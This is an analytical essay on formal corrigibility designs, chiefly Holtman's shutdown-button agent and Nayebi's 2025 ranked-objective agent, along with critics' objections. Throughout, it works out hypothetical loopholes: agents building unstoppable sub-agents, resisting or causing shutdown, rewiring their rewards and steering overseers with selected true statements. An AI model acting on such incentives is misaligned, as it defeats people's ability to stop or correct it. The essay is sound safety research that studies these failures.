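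Holtman gives his own example of a sub-agent that g_c does not cover. The agent builds a production line for petrol engines and puts a sub-agent in charge of it. R_S subtracts 2 for every finished petrol car but nothing for an engine, so the shutdown value stays at 100 whether or not anyone can stop the line. g_c therefore gives the agent no reason to include a stop function.

When people press the button, the main agent switches to electric cars, and the engine line keeps running. The theorem for condition 1 still holds, because an agent with only R_S would ignore the engines too. Even if the line had a stop function, the main agent would have to send the stop signal, and R_S rewards that only if the line is using something the agent needs for electric cars, such as steel or power.

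People could add engines to R_S, but then they would have to think of gearboxes, tyres and every other intermediate product before starting the agent. Holtman considers a general penalty for any sub-agent the agent has created that nobody can stop. To write it, people would have to define "created by the agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible.

*Corrigibility Transformation* contains a theorem about condition 4 for a different design of its own. The theorem covers every sub-agent and successor descended from the original agent, and requires each one to pass corrigibility on. The original agent can reject updates to its descendants as well as to itself, so it has no reason to avoid building corrigible ones, and a penalty discourages it from building ones that are not corrigible. According to the theorem, the resulting goal does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests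 an update. In practice, applying the penalty would still require a way to recognise which machines count as agents and which of those are corrigible.

Holtman's example of a hobby club shows why "stopped" is hard to define. Suppose the agent starts and subsidises a club where people enjoy building engines for its petrol cars. After someone presses the stop button, the agent will probably end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it may disband the club, or whether it must stop the members from carrying on with their own money. Holtman suggests using property rights to draw the line, so that stopping could mean reducing motion and energy use in the parts of the world that the agent owns.

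He also suggests that society could make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without. This would help if buying components were the easiest way for the agent to build a sub-agent.

In his conclusion, he proposes replacing full shutdown with a shutdown goal that makes the agent quickly accept a new R_N. People could then name the engine line in the new goal and describe how to close it down. This would give the main agent a reason to stop the line, but wouldn't help if the agent had already built a line it couldn't stop.

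### Would the agent keep its sub-agents stoppable anyway?

Holtman assumes that capable agents will avoid building unstoppable sub-agents even if none of these options is used. He calls this an emergent incentive because it arises from the agent's ordinary goals without anyone programming it. In an unpredictable world, an agent can't be sure which sub-goals it will need to pursue later. A sub-agent that it can stop and reassign is therefore more useful to it, even if the controls take extra resources.

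He first expects this to hold "in most situations", but a few pages later he says he has shown it for "all likely AGI agents", where AGI means artificial general intelligence. The earlier passage gives a reason to expect the incentive but contains no proof or simulation of it.

The argument is plausible for a lot of machinery, but it doesn't account for the button. Before the press, Holtman's agent plans as if R_N were permanent, so the prospect of a press adds nothing to the value of a stop function. Suppose adding a stop function to the engine line means making one fewer petrol car, a loss of 2 units. The agent sees a 1% chance that a new engine design will make the old line worth stopping, in which case the stop function would save it 100 units. The stop function's expected value is therefore 1 unit, so the agent leaves it out, even if people are certain to press the button the next day.

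The simulations provide no evidence for the emergent incentive, because the agent in the car factory knows exactly what will happen. A fair test would need events the agent cannot predict.

Another problem is that the incentive is to build sub-agents that obey the main agent, rather than ones that respond to the shutdown button that people control. If an accident scrambles the main agent's reward function, people may have no way to stop sub-agents that take orders only from that agent.

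Holtman noted in 2020 that building an unstoppable sub-agent can be a winning move in some competitive situations. For example, a rival car maker might abandon a market if it knew that the agent could not call off its own expansion. The agent would then gain from leaving out the stop function.

Holtman's 2020 paper includes a broader penalty that could strengthen the incentive. It penalises the agent for making the factory less able to serve a large set of other goals, such as making paperclips. Holtman expects such penalties to encourage the agent to build sub-agents that it can stop or reassign. An engine line that used up the steel needed for paperclips could trigger the penalty, but one that ran on spare capacity would not.

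In the same paper, he says that defining and proving safety properties for sub-agents is still a largely open problem. This is hard to reconcile with his unqualified statement in the 2019 paper that his agents satisfy all six conditions.

### The 2015 objection to penalty terms

Soares and colleagues had already considered penalizing an agent for deceiving its programmers, blocking the shutdown button or building other agents without one, and found the approach unsatisfactory. An agent that still stands to gain from misleading its programmers will look for ways to influence them that the penalty doesn't count as deception. They thought it was a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if everyone expects the search to fail. They compared adding the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted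 an agent that had no incentive to resist shutdown.

The correction function f_c largely avoids this objection because it removes what the agent would gain by changing when the button is pressed, rather than penalizing attempts to change it. Holtman similarly argued in 2020 against relying on penalties for manipulation, because an agent that could gain an infinite reward by persuading people to upload a new goal would be highly motivated to find loopholes in any penalty.

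The objection applies in part to the penalty g_c. The penalty gives the agent a reason, which it would otherwise lack, to keep its shutdown behaviour workable, rather than restraining an agent that wants to resist. But the agent can still benefit from finding actions that leave the shutdown value just above the threshold, such as building the unstoppable four-car line.

The safety zone is much closer to the toaster. Its penalty competes with an incentive to falsify the car count, and the decoy button is useful only if the agent might get past the sensors.

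### The case for layers

Holtman's answer comes from safety engineering. Nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical factories have several layers of protection that fail in different ways, so that no single failure causes a disaster. He wants the same for advanced agents and does not claim that any one layer is perfect. In his design, f_c removes the agent's incentive to resist changes to its goal, the cap limits what the agent could gain by cheating, and the penalties and physical barriers address the remaining risks. When people find a loophole, they can change the agent's goal to close it, and f_c is meant to reduce the agent's incentive to stop them.

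The best argument for this approach is that nobody has a complete alternative. Engineers cannot build a sensor that reliably detects manipulation. A camera might show a robot restraining someone on the way to the terminal, but it would not show that a conversation was misleading. The correction function requires only signals that engineers know how to provide. Soares and colleagues admitted they were not close to formalising an agent that understands it might be flawed.

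MIRI might not accept the second-best option, though. Its paper "Corrigibility" says that failing to produce corrigible agents seems to be reason enough to abandon a project. Holtman asks how to make an agent safer if people do build it.

Holtman compares his safety margins to those of bridge builders, who might divide the rated strength of steel by a safety factor of 3 to allow for things they can't calculate. The five-metre zone is a similar choice. Bridge builders also have what Holtman calls a safety culture, a shared set of written and unwritten rules for deciding when a margin is large enough. But unlike a bridge, an agent might search for weaknesses in its own design, and Holtman expects a complex learning system to have feedback loops that are even harder to analyse.

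Layers also work best when they fail independently, but several of these do not. The penalty for touching the button, g_c and the safety-zone penalty all depend on the agent predicting consequences correctly, so one flaw in its world model could defeat all three. The alarm for human responders is more independent because it can go off regardless of what the agent predicted. Layers like these can make an agent safer without making it meet all six conditions.

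### The six conditions compared

The table covers the agent with f_c and g_c. Every row assumes C1 to C3, the assumptions behind Holtman's proofs. Some failures in the last column occur only when an assumption does not hold.

| Condition | Holtman's claim | Support | Further assumptions | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down when pressed | Met | Theorem and simulations | People have written a good R_S | None if C1 to C3 hold; the Unstoppable Weasel breaks C1 |
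| 2. No incentive to prevent the press | Met with high likelihood | Argument and simulations | Disabling the button costs more than it gains; R_N has no button incentive | Disables the button for a tenth of a car; lobbies for a delay when people would fight back |
| 3. No incentive to cause the press | Met with high likelihood | Argument and simulations | Pressing the button costs more than it gains; R_N has no button incentive | Presses the button for a tenth of a car; takes a good bet that comes with a button-pressing arm |
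| 4. Successors obey shutdown | Met | Theorem that an incentive to protect R_S exists; simulations | The incentive is strong enough | Sells its correction function for six cars |
| 4. Sub-agents on the main task obey shutdown | Met | Simulation of one type of line | An unstoppable sub-agent would push the shutdown value below 5 | By calculation, an unstoppable line making four petrol cars a step |
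| 4. Sub-agents on sub-tasks obey shutdown | Met through an emergent incentive | Argument | The agent expects to need control for reasons other than the press | The petrol-engine line, if the emergent incentive is too weak |
| 5. Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Met, with an exception for g_c | Theorem about R_N plus g_c; simulations | The exception is acceptable | None if C1 to C3 hold and the exception is acceptable |
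| 6. Maintain what shutdown needs | Met | Argument and simulations | The agent is able to keep the shutdown value at 5 or above | No incentive remains once the penalty is unavoidable |

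## How critics examined the claim

Most of Holtman's critics responded in forum comments, and most had read only part of his 35-page paper. They objected to his wording, his assumptions about training and sensors, and the penalty g_c, which one reader thought would make the agent press its own button.

### Can training install the chosen goal?

An early objection came in a 2019 comment under Holtman's announcement. The commenter had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which is about training processes that produce systems with goals of their own. He or she placed Holtman's work among what MIRI calls "lonely engineer" designs, in which the agent cares only about some abstract mathematical object that nothing it does in the real world can change. The commenter liked these designs but thought they assumed far too much about people's ability to select an agent's utility function.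 People who train a machine learning system search for one that scores well rather than writing a goal into it, and the system they find may care about other things.

Holtman asked which of his agents the commenter meant. One agent in the paper has a reward function outside the world and fits the description, but the main results concern agents whose reward function is part of the world. After a closer reading, the commenter agreed that f_c works differently but still doubted that it would scale. The commenter compared it to penalties for side effects and named three difficulties. A penalty may miss something, someone has to decide how much performance to give up for it, and, hardest in the commenter's view, a system trained with the penalty may not learn to act on it.

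The worry about missed cases applies more to g_c and the safety zone than to f_c, which balances two values and doesn't need a list of forbidden acts. But the difficulty with training applies to the whole design. Holtman's proofs assume an agent that maximises whatever reward function is in its core. Suppose developers train a system on the full reward function R, and people press the button after step 6 in every training run. A system that has learned to build petrol cars for six steps and then switch to electric ones will score as well as one that has learned R. If people later press the button after step 3, the first system will keep building petrol cars until step 6. The theorems don't apply to it because it isn't maximising R, even though R contains f_c and g_c in the right places.

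Holtman read *Risks from Learned Optimization* before replying at length to one reader, and they agreed that learning makes the problem much more complicated. The learning agents discussed in his 2019 paper learn how the world works but are given their reward function. Another reader suggested restricting the search so that training could only produce optimisers of a known, safe kind, but admitted that it was hard to imagine exactly how.

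The commenter also argued that an agent with no interest in the button could still influence people in other ways to get a higher reward. Holtman agreed, and said the button was meant to let people correct bad influence once they noticed it, without the agent resisting. The commenter preferred to make agents myopic, so that they consider only the current episode's reward, though nobody knew how to do this reliably. Holtman doubted that myopia would last in an agent that can modify itself or build others, because every successor would need to be myopic in exactly the same way.

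*Corrigibility Transformation*, the 2026 paper with a different design, also relies on myopic agents. In its experiments, language models were given the corrigible goal in the prompt and behaved corrigibly. This is evidence that a model can follow such a goal when it is stated, but not that training would install the goal, which was the point in dispute in 2019.

### Objections to the abstract

In 2021, Holtman posted a survey of the meanings people had given to "corrigibility". He mentioned that researchers had developed agents that provably met more of the 2015 conditions, and linked to his own paper as an example. Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, replied that he had not yet looked at Holtman's paper and would be "very surprised" if it did what the abstract claimed. He named no error, but advised readers not to accept such large claims without careful checking. Holtman answered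 that the claims did not seem large to him, or hard to believe.

Alex Turner, who works on power-seeking in AI, had half an hour to read and reply. He read about six pages and said later that he was judging mainly the abstract. He objected, among other things, that Holtman proves an agent has certain formal properties and then calls it "corrigible", which readers will take to mean that it won't resist people. In his own work, Turner writes POWER in capitals for the quantity in his theorems and "power" for the ordinary idea, then argues separately that the two match.

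Holtman replied that mathematicians routinely use one word in both senses. In 2019, he had assumed that people in AI safety would connect "corrigibility" with the list in the 2015 paper of that name. Late that year he learned that they used the word in many ways, and in later papers he avoided it where he could.

The abstract supports the broader reading, since it describes a safety layer that adds corrigibility to "arbitrarily advanced" agents. Turner rephrased this as a claim that the layer makes such agents significantly less likely to resist people, and Holtman confirmed that he meant this. The theorems don't establish that claim, which is about real machines. Holtman also told Turner that he had defined six mathematical properties and proved that his agent meets them under stated conditions, but he had written only the first and fifth as equations. Turner could hardly have noticed this,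 since the equations come long after the sixth page.

If the claim were true, Turner reasoned, he could hand over AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, along with any utility function, and get back an agent that did useful work and never stopped people from deactivating it. He would have considered that a breakthrough. Holtman answered that he was offering something weaker, a technique that leaves a low but real risk of failure when people wrap it around a well-tested system. For this reason, he limited the result to "non-hostile universes" in the abstract. He added that AIXI has to learn about its world and can therefore make mistakes that his all-knowing agent can't, which could weaken the safety layer. He had warned in the paper that a powerful agent with an imperfect model of the world will seek out and exploit the model's errors unless it discounts uncertain predictions.

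### Recognising a button press

Turner's most technical objection concerned how the agent would recognize that someone had pressed the button. Holtman's reward function switches from one goal to another at the press, so the agent needs a way to identify that event in its model of the world. Turner said that nobody knew how to do this robustly. He asked how an agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 would distinguish worlds where people press the button from worlds where a rock falls on it.

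Any press of the shutdown button stops Holtman's agent, whatever the cause. He did not trust a learned detector to distinguish people from rocks in every future emergency, and preferred to accept an occasional unnecessary stop. He also pointed out that existing AI systems routinely and reliably read simple on-off signals.

This deals with the rock, but the opposite error is more dangerous. People may push the button while the signal stays at 0, because a wire has broken or because the agent has interfered with it. An agent that reads its signal perfectly would then keep working. Holtman's remote operations centre covers the broken wire, since the agent treats missing messages as a press, but the proofs don't depend on this hardware feature. In them, he assumes that the sensors report correctly. Turner complained that he had not seen the problem acknowledged in the pages he had read. The assumption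 appears a little further on, where Holtman defines the reward functions.

For agents that learn their model of the world, Holtman proposed testing the button in the conditions where the agent would work and then keeping those conditions the same. Turner replied that people might not survive the test, and asked whether keeping conditions the same would mean pausing the world forever. Holtman answered with the example of a paperclip factory whose owners confine the agent and keep out "crazy people" and radically new technologies. He said he was trying to reduce the risk and that zero risk was impossible. He would combine physical barriers, overseers willing to use a kill switch, penalties in the reward function and automatic interlocks.

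Turner's objection is stronger against an agent that rebuilds its entire reasoning system, because the new system may not represent the button in the same way. Holtman advised against building such an agent unless there were massive breakthroughs. This advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with an abstract that offers a safety layer for arbitrarily advanced agents.

### Does g_c make the agent press its own button?

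A later reader went further into the paper, spending an hour or two on the construction and skimming the proof and the sections on g_c, and then posted a summary in simpler notation. The reader accepted that f_c stops the agent from lobbying in the car factory, but thought that it gives the agent no reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour. The reader thought that g_c provides this reason but removes the indifference, so an agent with enough lobbying power would press its own button.

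The reader took g_c to be an extra reward for shutting down after the press and believed that Holtman had not adjusted f_c to match. If that were right, the conclusion would follow. Suppose that, in the factory that runs forever, g_c made electric production after the press worth 150 instead of 100, while f_c stayed at 100. The agent would expect 150 + 100 = 250 after a press and 200 without one, so it would lobby for an earlier press.

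But g_c is a penalty of 10,000 per step, and Holtman put it inside R'_N, the goal he uses to compute the correction f_c, so the correction already includes it. The penalty applies, for example, when a factory's electric line has broken for good. If nobody presses the button, the agent expects 200 from petrol cars and −100,000 from the penalty, for a total of −99,800. If someone presses it, the agent gets 0 from the shutdown goal and a correction of −99,800 − 0, which gives the same total, so the agent can't escape the penalty by pressing the button.

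The reader was looking for a plausible mistake, such as computing f_c from R_N. If Holtman had done that, the total after the press would have been 0 + 200 − 0 = 200, and the agent would have gained 100,000 by getting someone to press the button.

Holtman rejected the conclusion without giving this argument. He pointed to the simulation in which the agent with f_c and g_c prevents the fault in the electric line, and said that an incentive to press the button would have shown up there as `>` actions. This was a slip, because `>` stands for lobbying for a later press, and an agent that wanted the button pressed would produce `<`. The slip doesn't affect his point, since the trace contains neither symbol:

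`ppSppp#eeeeeeeeeee`

The `S` marks the step in which the agent prevents the fault.

Holtman also said that his proof would have been impossible if g_c created an incentive to press the button. That claim is too strong. The equation for condition 5 would still hold if R'_N itself gave an agent a reason to press the button, because his agent and an agent with R'_N alone would both press it.

Part of the objection still holds. Holtman explained that he designed g_c to preserve the machinery the agent needs after the button is pressed, and that it doesn't protect the button itself. An agent with the shutdown goal doesn't need a button, so if the factory agent destroyed its button, the shutdown value would stay at 100 and no penalty would apply. Protecting the button therefore depends on the physical set-up.

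### A machine that responds to the button

The most detailed technical dispute took place in the comments on johnswentworth's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), which describes an agent made of two parts that can each veto a plan. A reader asked whether he knew of Holtman's solution. He didn't, and after about an hour with the paper he thought it basically didn't work.

johnswentworth's main objection was that Holtman's agent should prefer successors that ignore the button. Before the button is pressed, the agent plans as if it will pursue R'_N forever, and a successor that stops when the button is pressed will do worse by R'_N than one that carries on. Holtman has a proof that the agent protects its shutdown goal. johnswentworth had not worked through the notation, but he suspected that Holtman had forgotten that f_c cancels everything the shutdown goal contributes.

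A defender of the paper cited its simulations of the second assembly line. The agent was indifferent to including a stop function when its design used f_c alone, but always included one when the design used g_c. The defender offered to program any world in which johnswentworth expected the design to fail.

In his example, the agent makes a single choice, at the start, between two machines. One makes a petrol car every step forever. The other makes petrol cars until people press the button, then switches to electric cars. He predicted that the agent with f_c alone would choose the first machine, which does not respond to the button, and thought, less confidently, that adding g_c would not change this. The exchange in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* seems to stop there, without a simulation.

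The sums are short enough to do by hand. With ten cars per step, to match the earlier examples, the agent with f_c alone expects these values at the time of the press:

| Machine | Shutdown value the agent will receive | Normal value added by f_c | Shutdown value subtracted by f_c | Total after the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | −200 | 200 | −200 | 200 |
| Obeys the button | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

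The prediction about f_c was right. The agent prefers the machine that nobody can stop, and it isn't indifferent, as the defender had thought.

Holtman's simulation gave a different result because his stoppable line waits for a signal from the main agent. The agent computes the normal value in f_c as if it will keep its normal goal after the press. Under that assumption it never sends the stop signal, so adding a stop function doesn't lower the value. A machine wired directly to the button would still switch to electric cars, and the lost petrol cars would lower the value. With f_c alone, the agent is therefore willing to build machines that it can stop, but it avoids building machines that people can stop without it.

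Holtman's proof does not contain the suspected error. The proof concerns changes to the reward function in the agent's own core, and these machines are sub-agents outside it. Suppose the agent replaced R in its core with R'_N, so that it would ignore the press. Its petrol cars would then bring −200 under the shutdown goal. The correction would still be 200 − 100 = 100, so the total would be −100, compared with 200 if the agent left R alone. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its own code obedient, as Holtman proved, but also to build a disobedient machine.

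Adding g_c reverses the choice, so the agent builds the obedient machine, contrary to the less confident prediction. The machine that ignores the button keeps the shutdown value at −200, so the agent would incur the penalty at every step forever. With the obedient machine, the penalty ends by the time people press the button.

This has a side effect that neither Holtman nor his critics mentioned in these exchanges. The obedient machine keeps making petrol cars until the button is pressed. If the agent has no other way to stop the machine, the shutdown value depends on how soon that happens. With n steps to go, the value is −200 + 300 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 18.7 for three steps and −3.2 for four. This falls below the threshold of 5, so the penalty applies, whenever the press is four or more steps away.

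Suppose the press is six steps away and the agent can bring it forward to the end of step 3, but only by acting in the first step. An agent with the shutdown goal would do so, which keeps the shutdown value above the threshold for that step. If the agent doesn't act, it incurs the penalty in steps 2 and 3, a loss of 17,100 after discounting, whereas acting loses it about 20 because the machine makes electric cars instead of petrol cars for three steps. The agent therefore brings the press forward, which breaks condition 3.

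The correction function can't prevent this, because an agent with R'_N alone would do the same. Holtman wrote that the contribution of g_c does not depend on when people press the button. That holds in his simulated factories, where no machine responds to the button directly. If a machine does respond directly, g_c can give the agent a reason to cause a press. The earlier reader had reached the same conclusion by misreading the definitions.

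johnswentworth also disliked the way Holtman worked. He thought that the paper added a patch for each new failure and that a design built this way would fail again in conditions nobody had considered. The defender agreed that fixed penalties such as the one in g_c were unsatisfying. The example of the obedient machine supports the complaint, since g_c repairs the choice of machine and creates a new incentive in doing so.

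johnswentworth also considered Holtman's model worse than the three-step model of 2015. It has many time steps, so the proofs need layers of recursive definitions, and it lets the agent observe everything. Holtman says that a realistic agent would see only part of the world, but the agent in his proofs chooses its action based on the complete state. johnswentworth had needed tens of minutes to discover that the agent acts as if R'_N were permanent before the button is pressed. He thought the definition should have made this obvious. Holtman's 2021 design does make it obvious.

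### Who has checked the paper

The first version of Holtman (2019) appeared as a preprint on 5 August 2019. Neither version names a journal or conference, and there seems to be no published peer review or independent verification of the main proof. The defender found the proof intuitive and urged others to read it in full, but did not post a line-by-line check in the exchange.

Researchers have examined other designs more formally. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), a paper for a conference on uncertainty in AI, analysed three existing algorithms for keeping people in control and introduced a fourth. Its abstract doesn't mention Holtman's agent. According to the abstract of *Corrigibility Transformation*, the existing literature specifies no goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. This conflicts with Holtman's claim, but the abstract doesn't identify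 an error in his work.

When the later discussion on LessWrong referred to "Holtman's neglected result", Holtman wrote that he couldn't fully blame people for neglecting a paper so full of dense mathematics. He was more upset that they had neglected the two follow-up papers, which he had written to be easier to read. He added that whether corrigibility is solved depends on which kind of corrigibility people have in mind and what they mean by "solved", and that he might agree that some kinds were unsolved.

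## A 2025 design that ranks its objectives

Holtman's correction function makes the agent's score the same whether or not people press the button. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University instead rewards the agent for asking permission, and sets that reward higher than anything it could earn from its task. He gives the agent five separate objectives in a fixed order of priority. He claims that they meet all five of MIRI's 2015 conditions, even if the agent sees only part of its world, acts over many steps and creates other agents.

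### The off-switch game

Nayebi's model is a version of the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced to study when an agent will let a person overrule it. In the original game, the agent defers because it is unsure what the person wants, so its choice depends on how reliable it thinks the person is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the agent's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on five statistics.

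Nayebi starts from a 2025 version by Garber and colleagues, in which the agent and the human each see only part of the situation. The agent makes its observation, sends a message, which may be empty, and then chooses one of three moves:

- a: disable the off switch and carry out the action
- w(a): propose the action and wait for a reply
- OFF: shut itself down

The human replies only if the agent waits, with either ON, which lets the action go ahead, or OFF, which shuts the agent down. Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information can make the agent less willing to wait. Nayebi avoids this by rewarding the waiting itself, so the agent waits regardless of how good the human's judgement is.

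### The five objectives

In order of priority, the objectives are:

1. Deference (U1). The agent scores +1 for waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down.
2. Access to the off switch (U2). The agent loses points in proportion to any change it makes in the probability that the switch works.
3. Truthfulness (U3). The agent scores +1 if every sentence in its message is true and −1 otherwise. An empty message counts as true.
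4. Low impact (U4). The agent loses points for changing a set of other things that the designers chose to measure.
5. Task reward (U5). The agent receives the value of the action if it goes ahead, or the value of being off if it doesn't. This value always lies between −B and B.

U5 takes the place of the normal goal. U4 adapts attainable utility preservation, a method that Alex Turner, one of Holtman's critics, published with colleagues in 2020. Designers choose k auxiliary measures, u_1 to u_k, each scored from 0 to 1. One might record whether the power supply works. The low-impact score is

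U4 = −(1/k) Σ |E_∅[u_i] − E'[u_i]|

E'[u_i] is the value the agent expects for a measure after its move and the human's reply, and E_∅[u_i] is the value it would expect if it did nothing in that step. If the agent's move lowers one of two measures from 0.9 to 0.7 and leaves the other unchanged, U4 is −(0.2 + 0)/2 = −0.1.

This is the definition in the workshop version, which Nayebi presented in Singapore in January 2026. In the first version, he compared the agent's expectations after the move with those before it, so a battery that ran down by itself would have counted against the agent.

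### How the weights enforce the ranking

In a strict ranking, a lower objective matters only when two options tie on all the higher ones. Nayebi approximates this with a weighted sum:

U = α1 U1 + α2 U2 + α3 U3 + α4 U4 + α5 U5

The weights fall from α1 to α5 and must also satisfy three inequalities:

α1 > α3 + ½ α4 + B α5

α3 > ½ α4 + B α5

α4 > (2B / |c_min|) α5

c_min is the nonzero low-impact score closest to zero, so its magnitude is the size of the smallest breach the agent can commit. Suppose that magnitude is 0.1 and the task reward lies between 0 and 1. By committing a breach, the agent loses at least 0.1 × α4 and gains at most α5, so α4 must exceed 10 times α5. The third inequality gives the same figure, because a reward between 0 and 1 has the same spread as one between −0.5 and 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 10.

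If α5 is 1, α4 is 11 and the smallest difference in impact is 0.1, the smallest breach lowers the agent's utility by 1.1, which is more than any task can add. If α4 were 9, the breach would lower it by 0.9, and the agent would commit the breach for a task worth 1. If the smallest difference were 0.01, α4 would have to exceed 100. To keep the weights manageable, Nayebi suggests rounding impacts up to the next step, so that a change of 0.003 might count as 0.1.

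The weights 19, 13, 12, 11 and 1 satisfy all the inequalities in this example. An agent that waits, tells the truth and has no impact then scores 19 + 12 = 31, plus its task reward. Like the penalty terms that Soares and colleagues rejected in 2015, these weights override the agent's reasons to misbehave but don't remove them.

### Is the weighted sum a single reward?

Nayebi uses an impossibility result to justify keeping the objectives separate. He argues that no single reward function can meet all five conditions in every world that contains a shutdown action, certain catastrophes that the reward function scores as good, and an action called REWIRE. REWIRE replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward, so an agent that maximises its total reward will choose it.

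A weighted sum is also a single number, but in the workshop version Nayebi argues that the impossibility result doesn't apply because the gaps between the weights make the safety objectives dominate the task.

With the example weights, though, the agent seems to have an incentive to rewire itself. The best ordinary step scores 32, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can expect at most 32 / (1 − 0.9) = 320 from ordinary steps. Even if REWIRE breaks every safety rule as badly as possible and scores −55 in the step when the agent takes it, every later step scores at least 64. Those later steps are worth at least 0.9 × 64 / (1 − 0.9) = 576, which brings the total to at least 521, so the agent rewires itself.

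The design therefore avoids the impossibility result only in games without such an action, or if the agent judges the future by its present objectives, as Holtman's agent does. The workshop version adds an auxiliary measure of whether the agent's objectives have changed, but the score of −55 already includes the largest possible penalty under U4.

### What Theorem 1 covers

Theorem 1 concerns a single round of the game. According to the theorem, if the weights satisfy the inequalities, every optimal policy has these properties:

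- The agent always waits for the human's reply.
- It leaves the probability that the switch works unchanged.
- All its messages are true.
- Its low-impact penalty is zero.
- Within these limits, it maximises its task reward.

According to Nayebi, these properties establish conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5 for one round. Condition 4 applies only to the longer game, because the agent can't create other agents in a single round.

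The argument for waiting is sound. With the example weights, the agent's lowest possible score while waiting is 19 − 12 − 11 = −4, which it gets if it also lies, has the greatest possible impact and earns nothing from the task. If it acts without approval, it can score at most −19 + 12 + 1 = −6. The agent therefore scores higher by waiting, whatever the human is like.

For the switch objective, Nayebi assumes that waiting never disables the switch. This is true of the waiting itself, but an approved action might damage the switch. People could agree to a repair without knowing that it will cut the switch's cable. The first version also made this objective empty by counting whatever state follows an OFF reply as a shutdown state, so the switch "worked" even if the agent kept running. The workshop version corrects this by recording whether the agent is on or off.

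### Statements the agent can't check

The proof that all messages are true has a gap. Nayebi compares a policy that sometimes produces false statements with one that replaces only the false ones. But whether a statement is true depends on the state of the world, part of which the agent can't see, so the agent can't replace a statement only in the cases where it is false.

Suppose the agent is 99% sure that a valve is closed, and the human will approve a task worth 1 only if the agent says it is. A false statement scores 24 less than a true one, so the 1% chance of error lowers the expected score by 0.24. The agent expects 31 if it stays silent and 31 − 0.24 + 1 = 31.76 if it makes the claim. The optimal agent therefore makes the claim and is wrong 1% of the time, which contradicts Theorem 1, under which every message from an optimal agent is true.

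This isn't lying in the ordinary sense. Designers could prevent it in this example by raising α3 above 50, but the required weight depends on the smallest chance of being wrong, which doesn't appear in Nayebi's inequalities. He could instead define truthfulness by what the agent has observed. The agent could then report without risk that its sensor shows a closed valve.

### Steering the human with true statements

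In Nayebi's proof for condition 5, the agent still has an incentive to influence whether the human presses the shutdown button, contrary to conditions 2 and 3. After meeting its first four objectives, the agent chooses the true, low-impact message with the highest expected task reward, given how the human will respond to each.

Suppose the action is worth 1 and being off is worth 0. If one true message would lead to approval 90% of the time and another 50%, the agent sends the first. If being off were worth more than the action, it would send the second. In both cases, it chooses its message to get the reply it wants.

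Nayebi relies on U4 to block statements that are true but misleading. One auxiliary measure in the workshop version is the highest probability with which anything in the environment could shut the agent down within a set number of steps while the agent does nothing. This measures whether people can use the switch, not whether they will, so a message that changes their minds about using it doesn't affect the measure.

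U4 can even give the agent a reason to get itself shut down. Suppose an approved action would score 1 but have an impact of 0.1, perhaps because it uses up steel, while a shutdown has no impact. Approval brings 31 − 1.1 + 1 = 30.9 and an OFF reply brings 31, so the agent will choose the true message most likely to make the human press OFF. This agent satisfies every property in the theorem, but its incentive to cause the press breaks condition 3.

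### Learned objectives

A real system would have to estimate the five objectives from data. Theorem 2 bounds the chance that an agent in a single round acts without approval, shuts itself down, makes a false statement or has an impact:

P(failure) ≤ (ε_ctrl + 4 ε_model) × (1/Δ1 + 1/Δ2 + 1/Δ3)

The model error, ε_model, is the largest difference between the learned total score and the true one. The control error, ε_ctrl, is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best plan. The three Δs are the margins by which waiting, truthfulness and low impact win. With the example weights, these margins are 2, 12 and 0.1, so the sum in the second bracket is 10.6. If both errors are 0.001, the chance of failure is at most 5.3%. If both are 0.01, the bound rises to 53%. At 0.02 it exceeds 100%, so it gives no information.

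The abstract describes the errors as mean-squared errors, which are averages, but the theorem uses the largest error over all possible histories. If a learned score is off by 10 in one case in a million and exact in the rest, its mean-squared error is only 0.0001, but its largest error is 10, and the bound no longer gives any protection. The bound also has the same gap as Theorem 1 about statements the agent can't check.

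### Theorem 3 and the discount factor

Theorem 3 extends the bound to T rounds. The agent now maximises the discounted sum of its weighted scores, with discount factor γ. For the guarantee to hold, each margin must be larger than

ε0 = 2 B_max × γ / (1 − γ)

where B_max is the sum α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + Bα5, the largest score possible in one round, ignoring its sign. This requirement ensures that nothing the agent could gain later is worth a breach now.

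Nayebi writes that when c_min is −1, the most favourable value, designers can meet the requirement for any γ below 1/3 by raising α4. But raising α4 also forces up α1, α2 and α3, which all count towards B_max. The low-impact margin is at most α4. α2 and α3 must exceed α4, and α1 must be about twice as large to give waiting an equal margin, so B_max is at least about 5 × α4. The requirement becomes α4 > 10 × α4 × γ / (1 − γ), which holds only if γ is below 1/11.

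When the smallest difference is 0.1, γ has to be below about 1/92. The agent must then value a reward in the next round at no more than about 1% of the same reward now, compared with 90% in Holtman's factory.

For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, which means limiting how high or low they can go. This can't help once γ reaches 1/2. If every reward lies between −M and M, no margin can exceed 2M, but ε0 is at least 2M for any such γ.

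The printed proof is also missing a step where it combines the margin with ε0. The gap can be filled, because the two policies being compared differ only in cases where the agent would have misbehaved.

### The published objection

The design has received little public criticism. The main exchange is under Nayebi's forum post, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, where a commenter doubted that anyone knows how to make ranked preferences work. An agent that maximises the expected value of its first objective will almost never find two options exactly tied, so in practice it will ignore the other four. The commenter thought the ranking could work only if the agent were myopic and could predict with certainty how its actions would score on the higher objectives. Low impact seemed the hardest objective to handle this way.

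Nayebi replied that the four safety objectives each test a single step. The agent satisfies U1 in each round by waiting, whatever happens later, and U4 compares one step with doing nothing. Only the task reward depends on the distant future, and it ranks last, so he argued that discounting does not affect the safety objectives. The commenter accepted that the formalism achieves its aim and said the challenge was to build a real AI that is myopic about the first four objectives.

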